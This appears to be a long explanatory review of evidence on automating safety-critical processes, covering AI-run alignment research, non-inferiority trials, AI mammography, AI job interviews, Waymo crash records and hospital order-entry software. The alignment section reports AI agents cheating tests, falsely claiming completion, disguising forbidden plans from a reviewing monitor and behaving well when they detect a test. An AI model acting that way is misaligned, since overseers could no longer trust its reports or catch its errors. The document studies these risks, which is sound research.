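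The argument concerns tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a model's good behaviour in experiments implies about its behaviour after release. Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, so the case against automation depends on agents' mistakes being harder to spot.

Agents' mistakes might be harder for reviewers to catch. One possible reason is that developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of obvious mistakes and 10 per cent of subtle ones. If human researchers make 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, 26 get past the reviewer. If agents make 5 obvious mistakes and 35 subtle ones, 32 get past, even though the agents make fewer than half as many mistakes in total.

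Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test of whether a model secretly pursues its own aims and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model could read the name and behave well during the test. A reviewer with years of experience looking for statistical errors may not think to check file names.

Evidence from agents with the same training is harder to combine because the agents tend to err together. The correlation formula for two checkers therefore has a counterpart for studies. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If they were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and they would all be wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5 per cent.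 An overall assessment that treated the studies as independent would be far too confident, even if each study's own uncertainty estimate were correct. Agents can also produce studies much faster than people, which leaves reviewers less time for each one and more hidden connections to find.

The safety of a very advanced AI might depend on arguments that people can't follow. Reviewers then couldn't find a mistake in those arguments, however much time they had.

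Scientists have corrected bad judgements before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this kind of correction works only if people survive the mistake, and that people might not survive the release of a dangerous AI.

The paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment on reviewers, but it cites evidence that agents produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 per cent of cases. The paper concedes that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Its claim that reviewers will miss more errors in agents' work than in human work is plausible, but nobody has shown it.

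### Research that experiments can check

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of this work. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether its explanation predicts new results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to rely on thought and argument.

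People have a good record of evaluating normal science because they can keep correcting their judgments with experiments. Carlsmith argues that much alignment research can be checked in the same way. For example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly in other ways, a result that others can repeat and probe. AI research has an advantage over biology, since researchers can examine a model's inner workings and run experiments at computer speed. If agents could do this experimental work reliably, people could use them to test methods for evaluating the harder, conceptual kind of alignment research.

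Carlsmith also explains why reviewing a colleague's work is easier than reviewing an agent's. A reviewer judges both the work and the process that produced it. Careful reading may be enough to catch a colleague's honest errors, because the reviewer has good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get it right. The reviewer has less reason to believe this of an agent, so the same reading provides less protection. Carlsmith suggests gaining more assurance by studying how agents generalise. If people can judge answers to physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train an agent on the first level and test it on the second. The result gives some evidence about how the agent will do on the third, provided it isn't deliberately misleading them.

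Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. He accepts that combining evidence into a case for releasing a model is at least partly conceptual work, and that a mistake there might be impossible to undo. They accept that agents can do tasks with clear success criteria. They differ mainly over how cleanly conceptual work can be separated from such tasks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine search for dangerous behaviour involves many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. If an agent makes those judgements badly, the experiment can look sound but measure the wrong thing.

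### Automated researchers against experienced ones

An August 2026 experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, done for Anthropic's fellowship programme, shows what agents can do when success is measurable. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes how they asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around safety rules. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each method for about half an hour on one chip and shared the results.

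The researchers scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. Raising a model's score on a deception test from 40 to 70 per cent, for example, closes half of the gap to a perfect score. They combined three to five tests for each behaviour, and a method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on all of them. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

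For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The agents' leading method also improved results on the hidden test for all ten behaviours, and the selected methods still worked on larger models. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

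The comparison gave the agents an advantage because they could learn from each attempt, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the experiment as a direct contest. The check on general abilities was loose, since a model could lose about 11 points on one of the tests and still pass. Every winning method made the model somewhat worse at following instructions, and for half of the behaviours the drop was 9.5 to 12 points.

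A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their proposals. None of these attempts produced a winning method. However, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision about whether an agent had cheated, so the true rate could be higher if the copies share blind spots.

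In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on automated safety audits to 65 per cent, not far below the 72 per cent of the version Anthropic released. The trial resembles the plan Bowkis and colleagues worry about, in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe. But the audits covered ten known problems, so the score is weak evidence about problems that nobody has thought to audit.

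Chen and colleagues chose their tasks so that a test, rather than a fallible reviewer, would decide whether a method worked. In Carlsmith's terms, this is number-go-up research. Their results are strong evidence that agents can do that kind of work, but they don't test Carlsmith's more ambitious claim about normal science, or the claim that reviewers will miss agents' mistakes on harder tasks.

An experiment could test the second claim. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest using finished research that is too recent for the agents to have seen, so that someone knows the right answer. To measure the change from the human baseline, the same reviewers would also need to look for errors in papers by people, without knowing who or what wrote each paper. Planted errors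 might be easier to find than those that survive training, so the experiment should include mistakes that agents made on their own and experts discovered only later.

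## Trials that compare an automated process with the human one

The most direct way to find out whether automation makes a process less safe is to run both versions on real cases. Researchers usually assign each case at random to people or to the automated version, then compare the resulting harm. A trial like this doesn't rely on the carry-over argument, because it gives the automated version its own record and uses the human process only as the standard to meet.

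### How a non-inferiority trial works

People who want to automate a trusted process often aim only to show that the machine is cheaper or faster than the human and not much worse. No trial can show that two error rates are exactly equal, because chance makes results differ. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers therefore fix a margin in advance, the largest increase in the error rate they would accept. They then calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the results reasonably well. The machine passes if even the worst value in that range is within the margin.

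Suppose clerks get 2 per cent of claims wrong, and their managers would accept a machine that gets up to 2.5 per cent wrong. The margin is 0.5 percentage points. If the machine is in fact exactly as good as the clerks, each arm of the trial (the clerks' and the machine's) needs this many claims:

cases per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 12,300

The 1.96 comes from a one-sided 2.5 per cent test, so a machine with a true error rate of 2.5 per cent would have a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. The 0.84 comes from 80 per cent power, so a machine as good as the clerks would have an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the clerks made 246 errors in their 12,300 claims, the machine could make up to about 263 and pass. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of claims needed. Testing a machine with a true error rate of 1.8 per cent would require only about 6,000 claims per arm,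 because its error rate is further below the margin.

A machine can pass a non-inferiority trial and still be worse than people. If clerks and a machine each handled 100,000 claims, and the clerks made errors on 2.0 per cent and the machine on 2.3 per cent, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.17 to 0.43 percentage points. The machine would be within the margin but clearly worse than the clerks, because the whole interval is above zero.

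### Choosing the margin

Someone has to judge how much worsening is acceptable, because statistics can't determine it. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that the existing drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, or by at least 2.1 points on a cautious estimate. The FDA decided on clinical grounds that a new drug had to keep at least half of the cautious estimate. The margin, meaning the largest acceptable increase in the death rate over streptokinase, was therefore 1.05 points, or about 105 additional deaths in 10,000 patients. A trial ruled out an increase that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

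That guidance covers whether a drug works and explicitly excludes using such trials to assess safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does cover safety, and says the margin should be based on an acceptable increase in risk, not chosen just because a trial could achieve it. If no trial of a feasible size could rule out a harmful difference, researchers should admit that they can't meet the standard.

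The acceptable margin also depends on scale. In a system that decides 10 million claims a year, a margin of 0.5 percentage points would allow 50,000 additional errors annually. If no decrease in safety were allowed, the margin would be zero, and the automated process could pass only if the trial showed it was better than the human one.

Carelessness is also more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial, because poor measurement can hide harm and let a bad machine pass, whereas in a trial that looks for a benefit it tends to hide the benefit. The European Medicines Agency warns that patients on a weaker drug may take more of other medicines, which makes the two drugs look alike. The same could happen in the claims office if supervisors noticed the machine's mistakes and quietly corrected them. The trial would then show only that the machine was safe with unusually alert supervisors, who might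 relax afterwards.

### Breast screening with a person reading every image

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence, because people have long trusted the human process and researchers have measured it well. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but many countries have too few radiologists to sustain this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of only about 70 per cent in Germany's programme, even with double reading.

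The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Transpara, a commercial AI system, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9 and two read each one scored 10, so a person still looked at every image. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group.

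The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12 per cent. The confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial's margin for accepting AI-supported reading was 20 per cent more, so it passed, but the results are still compatible with about three additional interval cancers per 10,000 women.

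AI also raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

The rise in sensitivity came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, while the published rates imply about 82 and 93 interval cancers (those found between screenings), a difference of only about 11. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should develop about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain some of the gap, but many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening anyway or would never have caused symptoms. Treating a cancer that would never have caused symptoms harms the patient for no benefit.

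The risk of such overdiagnosis is greatest for in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue. Screening found 68 of these with AI and 45 without, although about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the results as a sign of real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is plausible, and later screening rounds could test it. If AI is finding cancers earlier, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next round.

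MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist using this AI can replace two in reading most mammograms, but it provides no direct evidence about AI working without a radiologist.

### Letting AI clear the low-risk images

In AITIC, a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, the AI strategy went further and used a version of the same system to pass low-risk mammograms as normal without anyone reading them. According to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, mammograms that scored below 8 counted as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

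The trial was paired, meaning every woman's mammogram went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading. Comparing the two on the same images removes the chance differences between two groups of women. The paired design also made the trial safer, because radiologists could still find cancer in a mammogram that the AI had cleared.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, reports that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent. The strategy found 15.2 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 6.6 to 24.4), or 7.3 per 1,000 women compared with 6.3. But it recalled 14.8 per cent more women for further tests (9.0 to 20.6), and so failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives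 the recall rates as 4.8 per cent without AI and 5.5 per cent with it, but wrongly reports that the AI strategy passed that test.

Whether safety was "preserved" depends on which harm people mean. The AI strategy recalled about seven more women per 1,000, of whom one had cancer and six didn't. A false alarm can mean weeks of worry and sometimes a biopsy. Many women would probably accept six more false alarms for one more cancer found, and a health service could reasonably agree. But that would trade one harm for another, and the trial's results can't show whether the trade is worthwhile. The European Medicines Agency accepts that a clear gain on one outcome may outweigh a modest loss on another when regulators weigh all the results, but it doesn't allow researchers to widen a margin beforehand because they expect such a gain.

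AI alone handled the mammograms it classed as low risk, and none of those led to a recall, so the additional recalls must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support. The radiologists now saw mostly higher-risk images with suspicious areas already marked. Critics of the substitution myth would expect a change like this to affect people's decisions.

AI doesn't always lead to more recalls. In MASAI the increase was 8 per cent and could have been due to chance. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that recalls fell by about 20 per cent in Denmark's programme after it introduced AI, and stayed about the same in a large German study. In AITIC, detection and recalls were stable among women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

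ScreenTrustCAD, another paired trial, tested AI with no radiologist reading alongside it. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98 per cent as many cancers as standard reading (confidence interval 93 to 104 per cent). This result and AITIC's make it reasonable to let AI clear some images by itself, provided that someone tracks recalls and missed cancers.

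### When there was only one reader to begin with

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins Medicine compared 21,630 screening examinations from the two years before their centre introduced the AI tool Transpara with 24,520 from the two years after. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* that the cancer detection rate rose from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 12.3 to 12.8 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

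The American study was too small to rule out a benefit as large as the one in MASAI, where detection rose by 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the confidence interval for the change in detection between 1.2 fewer and 1.8 more cancers per 1,000. The researchers also didn't assign women at random, so other changes between 2022 and 2025 could have hidden an effect of the AI or looked like one.

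There are also good reasons to expect a smaller benefit in this setting. The main saving in MASAI came from dropping the second reading, but an American centre uses only one. Its radiologists also recalled about 12 per cent of women before they had AI, compared with 2 per cent under standard reading in MASAI, so AI may find fewer cancers that they would have missed.

Single reading can't be the whole explanation, because a Korean study that also used single reading found 13.8 per cent more cancers with AI support and no significant change in recalls. Another American before-and-after study reported a 22 per cent rise in detection, according to Radiology Business' *AI bolsters breast radiologists’ cancer detection rate, real world study finds*. That study used a different company's AI, and several of its authors had roles at the company. A randomised trial would help settle the disagreement,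 and one is registered for six American health systems, according to a registry entry reproduced on the website Syfrah.

At Johns Hopkins, AI classed 61.3 per cent of examinations as low risk. Radiologists recalled 8.5 per cent of the women in this group, or about 1,280, and eight of them had cancer. On these figures, letting AI clear the low-risk examinations would have spared about 1,270 women a false alarm, but screening would have missed eight cancers out of 171. The AI strategy led to more recalls in Spain, whereas the same rule could have prevented more than a third of recalls at Johns Hopkins, so the effect of automation depends heavily on how the people it replaces were working.

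### AI job interviewers

Randomised comparisons of this size are rarer outside medicine. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran one with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to offer the job.

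Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 per cent received job offers, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a person. The AI group was also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews. In a survey that only 14 per cent of recipients completed, 3.30 per cent of applicants who spoke to the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 per cent of those who spoke to a person.

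The experiment changed how applicants were judged as well as who interviewed them. Recruiters in the human group judged applicants they had interviewed themselves, but in the AI group they judged people they had never spoken to. They gave the applicants interviewed by AI higher interview scores and relied more on the language test. Some of the additional offers may therefore reflect more generous judging. But lower standards would probably have led to worse hires, and there is no sign of that. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6 per cent more likely to start and 6 per cent more likely to be employed a month later. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

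As in MASAI, AI took over a laborious step while people kept the final judgement, and the results were at least as good. Some of the work shifted to recruiters, who took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The experiment also measured success mainly from the firm's point of view. The harm applicants would care about most is wrongful rejection, and nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done.

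Technical problems affected 7 per cent of interviews, and about 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. If every call centre used the same interviewer, these applicants could be shut out of all of them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) adds that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job, so the result may not hold for surgeons or even for call centres in another country. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post with the firm after the study ended.

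### What trials miss

Trials are poor at detecting rare harms. The table uses the same formula as the claims example, with the margin in each row set to a quarter of the human error rate.

| Human error rate | Margin | Cases needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 0.5 in 100 | 12,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 in 1,000 | 251,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25 in 10,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 in 100,000 | 25 million |

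The MASAI trial had about 53,000 women in each arm, enough to measure the rate of cancers that affect one or two women in 1,000. By the rule of three, a type of harm that never occurred in the AI group could still affect up to one woman in 17,700.

A trial also tests one version of a machine over a limited period. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of an AI model, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. Although the newer version appears better, a clinic that double-reads only images with a score of 10 would send a different set of women to a second radiologist after the update. Doctors may also lose some of their skill over many years of working with AI, whereas MASAI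 enrolled women for 20 months.

Harms that nobody chose to measure can go unnoticed even in a large trial. Randomising individual women can't show what happens when every clinic in a country relies on the same AI, or whether trainees learn to read mammograms well when they see fewer of them. Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service. Results were equal overall, but there were disparities by salary and age, and among people who belonged to more than one group. Researchers can look for some of this in a large enough trial. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, but not for in situ cancers.

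## Safety records of automated processes in everyday use

An automated process in everyday use handles far more cases than any trial, so its record can reveal rarer harms. But nobody assigns those cases at random. The machine may get easier cases than people did, or be introduced while other things are changing. The company that runs it also often supplies the figures. Driverless taxis have a very large record. Smaller bodies of evidence on hospital drug-ordering software and AI for colonoscopy cover what happens to the people who remain in the process.

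### Waymo's crashes and the human baseline

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
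|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance has a large effect on a count of three, and the usual 95 per cent interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms it, so the number could rise a little. Even if it doubled to six, the rate would still be about 90 per cent below the human one.

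Waymo calculates the human baseline from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by almost half to allow for them. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because busy central streets have more crashes than quiet suburbs.

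The baseline also has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that counts only its own cars and miles has to compare its crash rate with the second rate. Using the first would make driverless cars look about twice as dangerous as they are.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Companies with driverless cars had to report even tiny scrapes to the government, while ordinary drivers leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or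 "maybe" for 159, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no driver.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, which was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75) than the human rate of 4.06. Its rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

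The two comparisons use very different human baselines. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of this gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the streets its cars use. A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 with the overall IIHS human rate of 1.49, uncorrected for unreported crashes, and Waymo's rate is still 55 per cent lower. The choice of baseline greatly affects the size of the benefit, but it is hard to find a reasonable baseline that removes it.

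### Limits of the comparison

Waymo chooses where its cars drive. Almost half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Neither comparison covers freeways, and the cities get little snow. Waymo's method can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes how many miles people drive at each hour.

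Driverless cars also often travel empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes nobody was in the Waymo car, which lowers its injury rate without making it drive more safely. Waymo reasonably replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Newer vehicles don't seem to explain the gap either. A 25-million-mile study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving recent models.

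Teoh and colleagues point out that doing better than human drivers doesn't make a car "safe", because those drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A careful, sober driver might be a fairer standard, but researchers don't know how many miles such people drive, which they would need to make the comparison. Comparing the taxis with all drivers still shows whether they do better than the driving they replace, which is what matters for road deaths today.

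Some of the evidence comes from Waymo itself. The law requires crash reports, and anyone can check them, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Most of its competitors publish little or none, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that all the operators have, but that method can't show whether they crash more or less often than people. Required reports can also be incomplete. After a car belonging to Cruise, a former competitor, dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the regulator found that Cruise had not fully reported the crash.

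The benefit also varies with the type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which uses Waymo's data, found no type in which the company's cars did significantly worse than people over 56.7 million miles. In the newer figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96 per cent below the baseline, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48 per cent below. In the IIHS study, the reduction in rear-end crashes was larger where the driverless car had more control. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than people do, while other drivers hit them from behind 40 per cent less often, though the interval for the second figure just includes no difference.

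Whether total injuries fall depends on which journeys the taxis replace. At Waymo's published rates, 100 miles in one of its cars carry about the same risk of an injury crash as 18 miles of human driving, so injuries fall if those 100 miles replace more than 18 that people would have driven. They rise if the passengers would otherwise have taken a train. If all of Waymo's miles came on top of existing traffic, crashes would increase from the first mile, so the company's argument that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased isn't right in general.

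### Why deaths are harder to count

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers at the time were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need this many miles without a single death to be 95 per cent confident of doing no worse:

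3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Proving a modest improvement takes far longer, because a small difference between two low rates is hard to distinguish from chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show that its death rate was 20 per cent below the human one. They concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

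Waymo has now driven almost exactly the shorter distance, 275 million miles. Its total passed 100 million only in July 2025, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and there has been at least one. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo was hardly to blame, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human statistics also include drivers who weren't at fault.

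The national average is also the wrong baseline for city streets. In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. That higher rate makes it easier to show an improvement. The table gives the miles needed for 95 per cent confidence that a fleet does better than each baseline, depending on how many fatal crashes it has had:

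| Fatal crashes so far | Against 1.09 per 100 million miles | Against 2.2 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo doesn't publish its fatal crashes separately, but they are included in the three or so crashes that caused serious injury or death. If only one of those was fatal, 271 million miles would be enough to show that its cars are in fatal crashes less often than people driving in these cities, but it would not be quite enough if two were. Waymo itself says it hasn't yet driven far enough to tell.

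Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. But human drivers would average only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so they would also have a one in three chance of having none.

These calculations also assume that one unchanging driver drove all the miles. Waymo has changed its software and hardware many times but pools the results from every version. It argues that dividing the miles by version would leave too few to compare, and it relies on separate checks before each release. The death rate of the current version is therefore less certain than the total mileage suggests.

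### School buses and flooded roads

Crash statistics leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be about to cross the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop arm out. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the regulator reasoned that similar incidents had probably occurred.

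NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in Waymo's cars, which would stop or slow down for a school bus but in some circumstances set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Every car in the fleet had the same fault because they all ran the same software, unlike human drivers, who each make their own mistakes. Shared software also meant that a single update could correct every car, and Waymo said it had finished updating them by mid-November 2025.

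The update may not have worked. In November 2026 the regulator opened a further inquiry, this time into whether the update was adequate, because most of the violations had happened after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is also looking into school bus incidents in Austin, including two that it dates to 12 and 14 January.

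*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if someone catches it. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and we can't tell whether Waymo's cars are worse without knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

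Two other federal cases from 2026 concern harm that the averages can miss. On 23 January, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In the other case, Waymo recalled its cars because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated the maps while engineers worked on a permanent repair. NHTSA records the interim measure as complete by 20 April.

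Limiting where a machine operates is a sensible way to manage a fault, and human taxi drivers also stay at home in floods. But the safety record then reflects both the cars and the company's decisions about when to send them out. Remote staff can also advise the cars when a situation is confusing. A company that ran the same cars in all weathers, with fewer staff on call, couldn't rely on Waymo's record.

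### Drug ordering in children's hospitals

The same kind of automation can have opposite results in two workplaces. Many hospitals have replaced handwritten prescriptions with computerized physician order entry, software in which doctors enter their orders. This looks like one of the safest things a hospital could automate, because the software removes illegible handwriting, can warn of a wrong dose, and leaves every decision to a doctor.

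In 2002, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced software for doctors to enter their orders, completing the change in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) compared deaths before and after the change in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*. Among 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals for specialist care, 39 of 1,394 (2.8 per cent) died before the change and 36 of 548 (6.6 per cent) died in the five months after it. After adjusting for how ill the children were, the researchers estimated that the odds of death were 3.3 times as high after the change (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

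The likelier cause was delay. They didn't blame wrong doses, and Upperman and colleagues (2005), in a separate evaluation at the same hospital, found that harmful drug errors became slightly rarer. Before the new software, staff wrote orders while a child was still on the way, so the drugs were ready on arrival. Afterwards, they couldn't enter an order until the child had arrived and been registered. A handwritten order took a few seconds, but an electronic one took a minute or two and about ten clicks. The hospital had also moved its drugs to a central pharmacy, so nurses could no longer take urgent ones from a supply close by. Doctors and nurses at the computers had less time at the bedside, where they used to talk to each other about the patient.

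The paper prescribing process let several people work at once, but the software made them wait for one another. The resulting delay of several minutes can be fatal for a child in shock, though it would matter little for one waiting for a routine antibiotic. A comparison of the prescriptions alone would have missed this danger and found the electronic ones at least as good as the written ones.

Longhurst, Parast and colleagues (2010) reported the opposite result in *Decrease in Hospital-Wide Mortality Rate Associated With Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, at Stanford, introduced the order entry system in November 2007. Over the next 18 months, the adjusted death rate was 20 per cent lower than it had been from 2001 until the introduction, which would mean about 36 fewer deaths. The confidence interval ran from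 0.8 to 40 per cent, so the true improvement could have been close to zero.

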